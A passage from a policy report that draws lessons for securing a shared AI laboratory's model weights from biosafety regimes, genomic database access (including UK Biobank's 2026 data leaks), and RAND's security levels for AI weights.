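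The programme also has a procedure for people who come across a dangerous organism by accident. A hospital laboratory that finds plague bacteria in a patient's blood, for example, must notify the programme and then register, hand the sample to a registered laboratory or destroy it, usually within a week. Laboratories reported 1,484 identifications of select agents from diagnosis or verification in 2024, and unregistered laboratories made a substantial share of these reports.

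An open AI laboratory could adopt a similar rule for a model that turns out to be dangerous. Its staff would report the finding at once and then have a few days to delete every copy of the weights or move it to the restricted tier. Reviews would have to be much faster than new registrations under the select agent programme, where one organisation applied in 2019 and got its approval in 2024.

### How often do infections and escapes happen?

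*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed recent count. It draws on journals, databases and news reports, and found 309 people who had caught an infection in a laboratory, eight of whom died. About half of the infections were *Salmonella* Typhimurium, many of them in a single American outbreak among students and laboratory workers. Only three infections involved organisms in the highest risk group. Procedural errors caused 69 per cent of all the infections.

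Blacksell and colleagues also found 16 escapes, 12 of which got beyond the laboratory's outer barriers. By far the largest was in Lanzhou, China, in 2019. A vaccine factory used expired disinfectant, and 10,528 people caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that usually comes from animals. In 2004, SARS spread from a Beijing laboratory and caused 11 cases. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus leaked from damaged drains at Pirbright in Britain and reached nearby farms.

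A newer review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), found 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. Three extra years can hardly explain why it found more than twice as many infections as the earlier review, so much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers searched and what they included.

Neither figure is close to a complete count. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents. It can also be hard to tell whether someone caught an infection at work or at home, especially if the disease is common locally. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections that Blacksell and colleagues found, which may partly reflect how much its laboratories publish about their accidents.

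A search of public reports can miss many laboratory infections. Blacksell and colleagues found three in Canada in almost 22 years. Canada also has a compulsory national reporting system, which *Multivariate analyses of risk factors associated with laboratory exposure incidents* (El Jaouhari, Atchessi and colleagues, 2022) used to study exposures. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) described nine incidents that led to infections in six years, about 11 times the yearly rate in the public reports. The numbers are too small to scale up to the rest of the world, but they suggest that the published totals are far too low.

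American reporting also has gaps. The current rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, cover only work with genetically engineered material. A draft that NIH (2026) published in August would extend them to natural microbes and require every incident in a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory to be reported. The public comment period closed in October.

The select agent programme received 273 reports of releases in 2024, which include needlesticks and spills. None made anyone ill. Of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment afterwards, 876 worked outside the secure laboratories, in organisations that had not registered, typically because they did not know in advance what they were handling.

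None of these figures gives a rate of accidents per hour of work, because nobody knows how many hours people spend working with dangerous organisms worldwide. Some evidence suggests that containment helps once something has gone wrong. Dhawan, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, analysed 1,126 incidents and found that higher containment was associated with a lower risk of deaths and outbreaks in their statistical models. The data include only known incidents, so they cannot show whether higher containment prevents incidents.

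An AI laboratory should expect the same difficulty with its own security record. If staff lose their jobs for reporting mistakes, the laboratory will probably record few of them. A small number of reports could then mean either that security is good or that employees are afraid to report.

### Smallpox in Atlanta and Siberia

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Governments later agreed to keep the remaining virus in only two places, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and Russia's VECTOR laboratory in Koltsovo, Siberia. A WHO committee oversees all research with the live virus. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the committee wants to keep the stocks for further research, and the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states meet, agreed in 2024.

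WHO sends independent experts to inspect both laboratories, normally every two years. They usually visit when the laboratory has been shut down for maintenance and decontaminated, so they can enter areas that are hard to visit while people are working with live virus. WHO lists an inspection of VECTOR in November 2025, during Russia's war in Ukraine, and one of the CDC in April and May 2026, after the United States had left WHO. International inspection of a very dangerous laboratory can evidently continue despite bad political relations.

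The inspections also seem to lead to improvements. In 2017, a WHO team found that the CDC had dealt with many of the problems identified two years earlier. It found nothing new that needed immediate correction, but asked for more work on some points.

However, inspectors can only check the places they know about. In July 2014, staff clearing out a laboratory on the NIH campus near Washington found vials of smallpox that had been in cold storage for decades, although the United States was supposed to keep all its smallpox in Atlanta. Former Soviet officials have also described a secret programme to develop smallpox as a weapon. Inspecting the official stocks could not rule out forgotten vials or a secret programme.

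The arrangement works partly because few people need the virus. Two laboratories can do all the approved research, and most governments are content not to handle the virus themselves. EFAI's members will presumably want to use its best models, so they would need to agree on much more than storage.

### The French-Chinese laboratory in Wuhan

After the SARS epidemic, France and China agreed in 2004 to build a BSL-4 laboratory at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Its design drew on a laboratory in Lyon, and French experts helped train its staff. Some French security officials opposed the plan because they worried that China might use the laboratory for military research.

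Construction of the Wuhan Institute of Virology's high-containment laboratory finished in 2015, and work with highly dangerous viruses began there around the start of 2018. France had expected about 50 of its researchers to work there over five years, but a 2020 Radio France investigation reported that this never happened. Alain Mérieux, the French industrialist who co-chaired the joint French-Chinese committee, stepped down in 2015, saying that the laboratory now belonged to the Chinese. In early 2018, American diplomats who had visited the institute reported a shortage of trained staff.

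France had the most influence while China still needed its designs and training. Once the laboratory was operating, France could do little to make China follow the rest of the plan. The partners in an AI laboratory should therefore have their own staff there and a right to inspect from the first day, because a host state has less reason to grant either once the computers are running.

The case matters more because of the dispute over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) describes a laboratory incident as the likely cause of the pandemic, while Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* calls that explanation unsupported. In June 2025, a WHO expert group reported that the available evidence suggested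 an animal origin, but that the group could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided the information it requested.

More French scientists in the BSL-4 laboratory might not have settled the question. Shi Zhengli, who led the institute's coronavirus research, told the journal *Science* in 2020 that her team did this work at BSL-2 and BSL-3. The research that later mattered most therefore took place outside the most secure rooms, where the French plan concentrated. An agreement that covered only the restricted tier of an AI laboratory would have the same weakness, because a dangerous model could first appear in the open tier.

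### Two dismissals in Winnipeg

Canada's National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg employed Xiangguo Qiu, a respected virologist who had helped develop a treatment for Ebola, and her husband, biologist Keding Cheng. In 2018, the agency that runs the laboratory learned that a Chinese patent named Qiu as an inventor, apparently without her employer's knowledge, and an inquiry followed. In March 2019, when concerns about her were already growing, the laboratory sent live Ebola and Nipah viruses to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Qiu had helped arrange the shipment, and managers had approved it.

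Security staff escorted the couple out in July 2019, and the agency dismissed them in January 2021. In an assessment that the Canadian government released in February 2024, its intelligence service concluded that Qiu had hidden close ties to Chinese institutions and had deliberately given them scientific knowledge and materials. Qiu denied wrongdoing when investigators questioned her. Neither scientist had faced criminal charges when the assessment was released.

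Qiu had permission to enter the laboratory, and the viruses left with official paperwork, so physical security was not the main problem. The first sign of trouble came from a public patent register, and counting vials would not have revealed it. An AI laboratory could check for undeclared jobs, grants and patents fairly cheaply, and could stop anyone under investigation from arranging transfers.

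Joint work with Chinese scientists was normal and often encouraged at the time, and the intelligence service objected to what Qiu had concealed. Her case therefore doesn't show that laboratories should stop hiring people born in China. A laboratory that treats every foreign connection as suspicious gives its staff a reason to hide harmless ones. It would do better to punish concealment and make foreign connections easy to declare.

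### The fight over the bird flu papers

In 2011, two research groups altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. NIH had funded both groups, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The scientists wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a human pandemic, and which changes in wild viruses health officials should watch for. Critics worried that publishing the work would help someone start a pandemic.

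In December 2011, an American biosecurity advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the papers without the details needed to repeat the work. Flu researchers agreed to pause similar experiments in January 2012, and the pause lasted about a year. Participants at a WHO meeting in February favoured full publication. In March, the American board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. The journals published both papers in full within three months.

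Nobody had a ready way to give the withheld details to the health officials and scientists who needed them while keeping them from everyone else. An AI laboratory would have to solve the same problem before withholding its findings. The argument also started very late. When the board made its first recommendation, the experiments were over and Fouchier had already described the results at a conference.

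The Dutch government objected separately that sending Fouchier's manuscript to *Science* in Washington would export sensitive technology, which required a licence under the EU's rules on dual-use goods. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. Erasmus MC went to court, arguing that the rules exempt basic scientific research. A court in Haarlem sided with the government in 2013. Two years later an appeal court set that judgment aside without deciding whether the exemption applied, mainly because Erasmus MC already had its licence and so no longer had a stake in the outcome.

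A laboratory with members outside the EU could face this problem regularly. Even a draft paper or a set of test results might count as an export if a researcher in Paris emailed it to a colleague in Montreal. The partners would be wise to agree on licences before the first project starts, since Fouchier had to wait for his after he had finished his paper.

### American policy since May 2025

The bird flu dispute helped prompt an American policy on dual-use biology in 2012, and the government has revised its rules several times since. The most recent overhaul began on 5 May 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order on risky biological research, a day before a new oversight policy from the previous administration was due to take effect. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related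 to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, but they took more than 14 months.

The new policy, dated 20 July 2026, ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers work that makes a biological agent more dangerous, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could have serious consequences for society. If a project might produce such a result but doesn't aim to, a new independent board has to review it first, which should normally take no more than 90 days.

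The policy also bans funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern", and for research abroad by people or institutions on a similar list. Work in other countries can continue if the funding agency is satisfied with the local oversight. The policy does not cover most privately funded research, and the government concedes that it would need new legislation to stop dangerous work everywhere.

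Older American rules relied heavily on lists of named organisms. The new policy classifies projects by what they might produce, which suits a field where people can make a harmless organism harmful, but it is harder to tell which projects are covered. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of stricter rules think the wording is too vague. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, that the broad categories could hold back work on infectious diseases. It would rather the government invest in safer facilities and training.

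The rules on unexpected results are clearer. If an experiment may have crossed into the banned category, the lead scientist must stop it immediately and inform the university and the funder within 24 hours. Scientists who fail to report could lose federal funding for up to five years. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the projects whose leaders declared there was nothing to review. An AI laboratory could use the same kind of audit to check on project leaders who would rather not test for dangerous abilities.

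Cobb (2026) notes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that projects NIH had already flagged must stay suspended until agencies finish their guidance and review procedures.

The policy restricts computational work much less. Scientists may still use software to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a person, institution or country of concern. The restrictions apply once a proposal includes making such an agent in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the policy calls for officials to monitor AI but does not ban its use in hazardous biology. An AI laboratory that tested whether models can design viruses could therefore comply with the American rules without any of the biosafety controls described above.

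### Which controls would work for AI?

Graded containment would transfer well to AI research, particularly setting the level by procedure. A visitor who sends monitored requests to a restricted model could work under fairly light rules. An engineer who trains the same model to stop refusing harmful requests would need stricter ones, and moving the weights to another machine might need the strictest. Grading each procedure would be more useful than giving each model a single permanent grade, and it would leave more of the work open to visitors.

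Outside inspection would also work for AI laboratories, but the visits should differ from those to the smallpox laboratories because inspectors would learn little from an AI laboratory that had shut down for maintenance. They would need to see the access records, interview staff and watch people at work, sometimes without notice, as already happens at select agent laboratories. The partners could publish a short version of each report, leaving out anything that would help a thief.

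Background checks are also worth copying, but mainly as a first filter. Refusing 18 people a year may have prevented serious harm, but there is no way to tell from the figures. The checks were designed for a fairly stable group of employees, and a laboratory with many short-term visitors would have more people to vet and less time to get to know them.

Inventories transfer poorly from biology laboratories to AI laboratories. They are imperfect even for microbes, because a thief can take a trace of a culture, grow more and leave the number of vials unchanged. But the thief still has to reach the freezer, carry the material out and keep it alive, whereas someone may copy model weights from another country. A complete list of authorised copies would not show that no other copy exists, but an AI laboratory should still keep one, mainly so that it can delete copies it doesn't need and knows which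 machines to monitor.

Smallpox is beginning to pose a similar problem. Its genetic sequence has been public since the 1990s, and in 2018 Canadian researchers reported rebuilding horsepox, a related virus, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. The vials in Atlanta and Koltsovo are still worth guarding, because few people have the skills to turn a sequence into a live virus. Someone who steals an AI model's weights can skip that step, because the weights are already a finished model.

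## Does control last after data access is granted? Evidence from genomic databases

Genomic databases hold files that people can copy as easily as model weights. For almost 20 years, the organisations that run them have given outside researchers access to human genetic data while trying to keep some control over what happens to the data. For much of that time, they sent approved researchers a copy and relied on a contract for that control.

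Geneticists need data on very many people because common diseases often depend on many differences in DNA that each change a person's risk slightly. A single hospital rarely has enough patients to find these differences. But a genome can identify the person it came from, reveals something about their relatives, and can't be changed after a leak like a password. Volunteers may also have agreed only to certain kinds of research, so the database's operators have to keep a record of what each group was promised.

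### How pooled data gave people away

Before 2008, geneticists generally thought it was safe to publish summaries of genetic data. A diabetes study could report what share of its patients carried each genetic variant without publishing anyone's individual data.

Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, undermined that assumption. They wanted a forensic method for telling whether a known person's DNA was present in a mixture from many people. The method compares the person with the mixture and with a reference population of similar ancestry, at a large number of places where people's DNA commonly differs. At each place, it calculates

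D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

Y is 0, 0.5 or 1 if the person has zero, one or two copies of a variant, respectively. P is the variant's frequency in the reference population and M is its frequency in the mixture. If D is positive, the person is closer to the mixture than to the population.

Suppose someone has two copies of a variant whose frequency is 0.300 in the population and 0.301 in the mixture. D is 0.700 − 0.699, or 0.001, which means nothing by itself. But if the person's DNA is in the mixture, it shifts the frequencies slightly towards their own at every place, while chance differences tend to cancel out. The shift therefore becomes detectable over hundreds of thousands of places. Homer and colleagues detected people who had contributed less than 0.1 per cent of the DNA.

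A published summary is also a kind of mixture, so someone who had a neighbour's genetic data could test whether the neighbour was among the diabetes patients and learn the diagnosis. NIH responded in August 2008 by taking the summaries off the public part of its database and making researchers apply for them, but it could do nothing about copies people had already downloaded.

The attack requires data on the target's DNA, so the danger to most volunteers was probably small. In 2018 NIH made the summaries public again for most studies and kept the restriction for sensitive ones. This is a useful precedent for moving an AI laboratory's work from the restricted tier back to the open one, but NIH took ten years, and a laboratory should guard against a similar delay. It should also expect that new methods will sometimes extract sensitive information from old publications that looked harmless,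 as Homer's did.

### Applying for a copy

NIH's main archive for this kind of data is dbGaP, the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes. An epidemiologist in Lisbon who wanted to use it to study heart disease would have to name the datasets, describe the research and list the colleagues who will work on it. An official with authority to sign for the epidemiologist's university would also have to approve the application, so the university shares responsibility for what its staff do.

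An NIH data access committee then decides whether the proposed use fits the volunteers' consent. If the volunteers agreed only to cancer research, the committee should refuse, however good the heart study is. If it approves, the epidemiologist may download the data under a use agreement that forbids trying to identify anyone or sharing the data with unapproved people. Approval lasts a year. To continue, the epidemiologist has to report on progress and apply for renewal. When the project ends, the epidemiologist has to delete the data. NIH can suspend people who break the rules.

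The European Genome-phenome Archive, run by institutes in Britain and Spain, stores data in a similar way but lets whoever collected the data decide who can use them. Each hospital or research consortium has its own committee and agreement. This keeps control with the people who made promises to the patients, but a researcher who needs ten datasets may need approval from ten committees. Some answer in days or weeks, but others take months. A shared AI laboratory that borrowed models from several companies could end up with the same arrangement if each company insisted on approving every user.

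#### Codes and passports

The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international standards body, has tried to speed this up with two standards. Its Data Use Ontology turns consent conditions into codes that software can read. One code allows general research use, another limits a dataset to a named disease, and others exclude commercial use or require ethics approval. Software can then find the datasets that a heart researcher at a university may apply for, which leaves the committee more time for difficult cases.

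The second standard is a digital passport for researchers. It contains "visas", which are signed electronic statements from organisations that know the researcher. A university might confirm that someone works there, and a data access committee might confirm that it has approved them for a dataset. A database checks the signatures and expiry dates before letting the person in.

An AI laboratory could use both ideas. A code on each model could state whether outsiders may fine-tune it or only send it requests, and a visa could show that a tester had passed a security check in their own country. But a visa controls only access. When it expires, the researcher can no longer use data on someone else's computer but keeps any copy already downloaded. A visa also cannot show that the person using it is the one named in the passport.

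### What happened to UK Biobank's copies

UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers, has tried both sending researchers copies of the data and having them analyse it on its own platform. It opened to researchers in 2012. Rocher and Morley report in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that more than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used the data and published over 18,000 papers.

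UK Biobank follows the Five Safes, a British framework for checking whether the data, projects, people, settings and outputs are safe. It removed names and addresses, checked researchers and their plans, and reviewed their publications. The weak part was the setting, because the researchers worked on their own computers. UK Biobank relied on a contract, usually for three years, that required researchers to keep the data secure and delete it when the contract ended. By mid-2024 it had supplied downloads to more than 4,000 projects.

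UK Biobank first moved researchers to its own platform for practical reasons. It explains that sequencing every volunteer's whole genome would produce petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and storing a copy would cost each research group millions of pounds a year. In 2021 it launched a cloud platform where researchers could analyse the genomes without downloading them. Researchers could still download smaller datasets until 2024, when UK Biobank required nearly everyone to use the platform for new data.

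Copies of UK Biobank volunteers' data have turned up in public. Journals encourage scientists to publish their code so that others can check it, and some scientists uploaded the data along with the code. UK Biobank found the first case in 2022, according to its chief executive (Collins, 2026). By April 2026, Cynddl had counted 110 takedown notices to GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, covering 197 repositories and 170 developers around the world (*UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*). The Guardian found one file containing hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people.

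These were mostly careless mistakes by people UK Biobank had approved, and better screening of applicants would probably not have prevented them. UK Biobank has since required security training, scanned code-sharing sites daily and suspended a major American university because one of its researchers was careless.

Deletion has been harder to enforce. In a report published in June, UK Biobank's oversight committee found that about 700 institutions whose agreements had ended had not confirmed deleting their data (UK Biobank, 2026). Some may have deleted the files without confirming it, but UK Biobank had no way of telling which. Its contracts allow it to audit institutions, and the committee now wants it to do so.

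#### How much harm did the leaks do?

UK Biobank and its critics disagree about how serious this is. Collins told volunteers that there was no evidence of anyone being identified against their will, and that identifying someone would require matching the data with information from another source. Rocher and Morley reply that individual records in large health datasets are often unique, and that the Guardian picked out a volunteer using two easily known facts. Collins answers that the volunteer had willingly given the newspaper those details.

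Both can be right. Perhaps nobody has been harmed so far, but friends, employers and journalists often know the kind of facts that the Guardian used. The lack of known cases is also weak evidence, because someone who identified a volunteer to embarrass or blackmail them would have no reason to tell UK Biobank.

### How data left the controlled platform

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous email told UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff looked through more than 160 listings. Most offered summaries that were already public or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer records of individual volunteers. Alibaba removed them, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

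The oversight committee concluded that the data in all three cases had come from the platform. UK Biobank had marked its own files there so that nobody could download them, but researchers could still download files they had created, because they need to export their results. If someone rearranged the volunteers' records and saved them as a new file, the platform treated the file as results, and no person or program checked its contents.

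In two cases, the hospitals told UK Biobank that the person responsible was not registered on the project. A postgraduate at one hospital and a temporary employee at the other had used a registered colleague's account. The third case is still unclear. A screenshot in the listing matched data supplied to one Chinese hospital, while the dataset itself matched data supplied to another. The committee warned that it relied heavily on the institutions' own accounts, which it had little opportunity to check.

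UK Biobank could trace the screenshots because the volunteers' code numbers in them matched those it had given to particular projects. An AI laboratory might do something similar by marking each authorised copy of a model's weights with its own tiny, harmless changes. The marks would help the laboratory find out who had leaked a copy, but not recover it, and a thief might be able to remove them by retraining the model.

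UK Biobank's own monitoring had missed the listings. The company that runs the platform flags unusual downloads only after they happen, and the committee noted that its older access logs might be incomplete. A laboratory should therefore keep its own records and be able to stop a suspicious transfer before it finishes.

#### Six months without a platform

UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone on 23 April, stopping the analyses that were running, and expected to reopen it in early May. It emailed 28,582 researchers, some of whom replied that they were likely to miss deadlines for theses and funded projects. UK Biobank also stopped accepting applications for new projects and hoped to start accepting them again in late 2026.

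The reopening took much longer than planned. UK Biobank needed outside experts to confirm that the platform was secure, and the public bodies that supply health records had to agree, according to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that in mid-November the platform had passed the security check but still lacked official approval. The University of Manchester's notice for a December meeting, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), describes a staged reopening.

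Collins (2026) announced in *UKB-RAP* that researchers will not be able to download anything at first. Staff will then check a limited number of results by hand, and UK Biobank hopes to automate the checks by early 2027. Institutions will regain access only if they have completed their training and reports and confirmed that they deleted the data from finished projects. This gives UK Biobank more leverage over old copies of its data than the contracts did, because institutions that do not comply lose access. It has no such leverage over institutions that no longer need the data.

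The oversight committee thinks a repeat "should no longer be possible" once the checks are working, which seems too confident. A check on downloads would have caught large tables of patient records, but someone could still photograph a screen or hide a few records in a file of results. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre is more modest, saying that the platform and its restrictions address a structural weakness, the reliance on trust, and reduce the chance and consequences of another leak.

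#### Review after approval

Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argue more broadly from the case that reviewing researchers before giving them access is not enough, and that oversight should continue for as long as people use the data. Logs and secure platforms help only if an institution is accountable for what they reveal. They want the continued oversight to be proportionate and to add to the existing review.

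The Department of Health and Social Care's guidance, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), published in July, concentrates on the Five Safes, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). UK Biobank was already following that framework when its data appeared on GitHub and Xianyu. The five questions are sensible, but an organisation can answer "Are the settings safe?" with anything from a signed promise to a locked computer. An AI laboratory that adopted the framework would need to specify which answers it accepts for each kind of model.

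### NIH's new rules for borrowers

NIH still lets many researchers copy data to their own computers, but since 25 January 2025 new and renewed agreements have required those computers to meet NIST SP 800-171, an American government security standard. WashU's *NIST SP 800-171 Compliance for Controlled-Access Data Security* (2025) describes the standard's 110 controls, arranged in 14 groups, as time-consuming and expensive to set up and maintain. Universities had previously needed the standard mainly for defence and NASA contracts, according to CASC (2025), an association of academic computing centres.

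The researcher and the institution have to attest that they comply. If they use a commercial cloud service, they have to attest for that too, according to the University of Maryland, Baltimore. But an institution can attest before it has met all the controls if it has a plan to meet them. The University of Kentucky's *Extracted Questions and Answers from NIH Security Best Practices* (2025) records this answer from an NIH training session, along with a warning that misleading statements could lead to action against the institution and the researcher.

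This is stronger than UK Biobank's old contract because it names specific precautions. It could make outside hacking harder, but it would do less to stop an approved researcher from uploading the wrong file. NIH also relies on borrowers to describe their own systems. The rules are stricter in one respect for people who build software platforms that use the data. These developers must report violations to NIH within 24 hours and send a fuller account within three working days, according to COGR (2024), an association of American research universities. A shared AI laboratory should ask for the same reports from anyone who holds its models.

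#### The bar on six countries

In April 2025 NIH also barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled databases. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) includes Hong Kong and Macau in the ban. According to the University of Marburg's *Researchers from China and five other ‘countries of concern’ barred from NIH* (2025), the ban covers 21 databases on subjects including cancer, brain disease and genetic variation, and stops joint projects with partners in those countries if the projects use these databases. NIH told Fierce Biotech that it was ending projects already under way.

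Critics think the ban will damage research. Scientists in China had used one of the cancer databases heavily, and Yicai's *US access ban to biomedical data to hinder innovative intl cooperation projects* reports that experts in genetics and cancer expected the ban to affect important international collaborations. This harm is plausible, particularly for work on rare diseases and on variants that are more common in some populations than in others. But these were early predictions, and it is hard to measure how much research the ban has prevented.

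NIH's ban is based on an institution's location, so a Chinese scientist at a university in Boston can still apply, while an American working in Shanghai cannot. The American nuclear weapons laboratories instead exclude people by citizenship. Restricting access by location makes some sense when data is stored on the recipient's computer, because NIH cannot easily inspect a server in Shanghai or enforce a contract there.

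UK Biobank's experience offers some support to both sides. The three institutions it first banned over the Xianyu listings were all in China, as was a fourth hospital banned with them, so a similar rule might have prevented those exports. But one in five successful applications to UK Biobank had come from China, so the rule would also have excluded a large share of its users. It would have done little about GitHub, where the developers came from many countries.

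A ban also does not remove data that researchers have already downloaded. NIH can order an institution in a barred country to delete its copy, but it has less influence over that institution because the institution can no longer apply for anything.

### Should an AI laboratory lend its weights?

UK Biobank, one of the largest controlled biomedical databases, had largely stopped offering downloads a year before CFG cited such databases as a precedent for lending model weights to verified researchers. Its history is a fairly strong argument against lending a dangerous model, because UK Biobank screened researchers and had signed contracts with them but still could not establish who had deleted their copies of the data.

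The comparison with UK Biobank is inexact because a large model's weights are unlikely to be uploaded to a code repository unnoticed. Research groups could upload a UK Biobank table by accident because it was small and sat in the same folder as their code. An accidental leak is more likely with a small add-on file, which researchers often use to store the effects of fine-tuning. Such a file is dangerous by itself if it removes the refusals of a model that anyone can download, but one that fits only a restricted model is of little use without that model's weights.

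Deliberate leaks may be worse for model weights than for health records. A stolen record can hurt one volunteer, and the thief usually has to work out who that is, while stolen weights could help someone attack people who had no connection with the laboratory. However, a genome stays sensitive for life, and a model may not stay sensitive that long.

A laboratory could reasonably lend a model's weights when similar ones are already public, or when a mistake would be embarrassing but not dangerous. If a model has failed its safety tests, the laboratory should host the research itself, using structured access. Exceptions should be rare and have an end date. About 200 institutions still had exemptions from UK Biobank's download restrictions, some because medical imaging researchers had found that the platform lacked the tools they needed. If a laboratory's platform cannot support a type of experiment,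 improving the platform is safer than sending out the model.

#### Hosting needs an exit check

UK Biobank put its data on a platform about five years before it had a working check on what people took away. An AI laboratory should have such a check working before it opens its restricted tier. It should also make accounts hard to lend. UK Biobank has added a second login step, but a user can still give a colleague both the password and the code, so the laboratory may need to restrict the most sensitive work to known machines or supervised rooms.

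UK Biobank estimated that checking by hand would take about 80 full-time staff for nearly 5,000 researchers a month, or about one for every 60. At that rate, a restricted tier with 300 users would need five checkers. The real number could be higher, because a checker can recognise a table of patients fairly easily but may need specialist knowledge to see that test results would help someone attack a water company.

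Models can also carry protected data out of a platform. The oversight committee warned that if researchers train a model on volunteers' records, someone may be able to make the model reproduce those records. The weights would look like a research result while containing some of the data. The University of Pittsburgh notes that NIH has restricted the use of its controlled data for generative AI models. A shared laboratory that trained models on health records would have to treat the weights as sensitive even if they were useless to a hacker.

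Hosting has one serious disadvantage that lending does not. When UK Biobank found a weakness in its platform, thousands of researchers who had done nothing wrong lost access for more than six months. People with valid downloaded copies could presumably carry on. An AI laboratory can reduce this risk by building its platform so that it can close one project or one kind of access at a time, and by agreeing beforehand who may order a full shutdown and what they have to show before it reopens. If seven governments each had to approve the reopening, the wait could be longer than UK Biobank's.

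## Can model weights be secured among visiting researchers?

A laboratory that keeps dangerous model weights on its own machines has to protect them while using them every day among many people it did not hire. How difficult this is depends mainly on who wants to steal them.

### Five levels for five kinds of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the usual scale for the security of model weights. It groups attackers by their skills and resources and describes the security that would probably stop each group. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, including government specialists and security staff from leading AI companies.

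| Level | Attackers it should stop | Illustrative example |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A student trying out free hacking tools |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | A hacker who tries a hundred organisations and robs the weakest |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | A ransomware gang, or an engineer who takes a bribe |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking services | A foreign agency with the laboratory on a long list of targets |
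| SL5 | Those services' top-priority operations | The same agency with the laboratory at the top of its list |

SL5, the highest security level, is much harder to reach than the level below it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an SL5 attack to the work of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who can spend years and up to $1 billion on it. It claims only that SL5 security "could plausibly thwart" such an operation.

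RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to protect than the rest of an AI company's secrets. A leading model takes up terabytes, so a thief needs time to copy it, and most people who use a model never need to read the file. RAND's measures for SL3 therefore include interfaces that let people use the weights but make copying difficult, a form of structured access.

As of 2024, RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, whose weights had leaked permanently. Both developers had shared the weights with outsiders. Meta had sent LLaMA to approved researchers, and Mistral, a French company, had shared a model with an early customer whose employee leaked it.

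### Where the leading companies stand

OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, according to security reviews reported by the Financial Times on 4 December 2026 (summarised in EconoTimes, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, 2026). Anthropic disputes the newspaper's description of the reviews. It objects that RAND assessed the company without access to its internal systems (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, 2026).

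That is a fair reason to doubt the exact grade, but Anthropic's risk report from August supports a similar conclusion. According to Faisal, the report describes sophisticated insiders, and state hackers who use previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for Anthropic's current safeguards, and says that no other leading developer does better. The companies are trying to improve. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA.

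A shared laboratory would have less money and far more visitors than either company, so even SL3 would be hard to reach. The companies would probably require at least that level before lending their models, since they have little reason to lend a model to a laboratory where it would be easier to steal.

### What SL5 would require

Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility or plan can both make full use of a leading model and defend it against the most determined states. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security engineers from the leading companies, wants to make this possible by 2028 or 2029, so that companies could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first draft of its standard, from March 2026, concentrates on measures that take years to arrange.

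All computers connected to the weights would be in a "Red Zone", which follows American rules for rooms where people handle secret intelligence. Its walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier that muffles sound and blocks radio signals, and it has no windows unless a safety code requires them. People must leave their phones outside and enter through a small lobby with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague.

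Nothing in the Red Zone connects to the internet. The weights are kept on an even more isolated group of machines, called a weight enclave, which must be in a single building. These machines run only software that staff have tested and digitally signed, and hardware limits how much data can leave.

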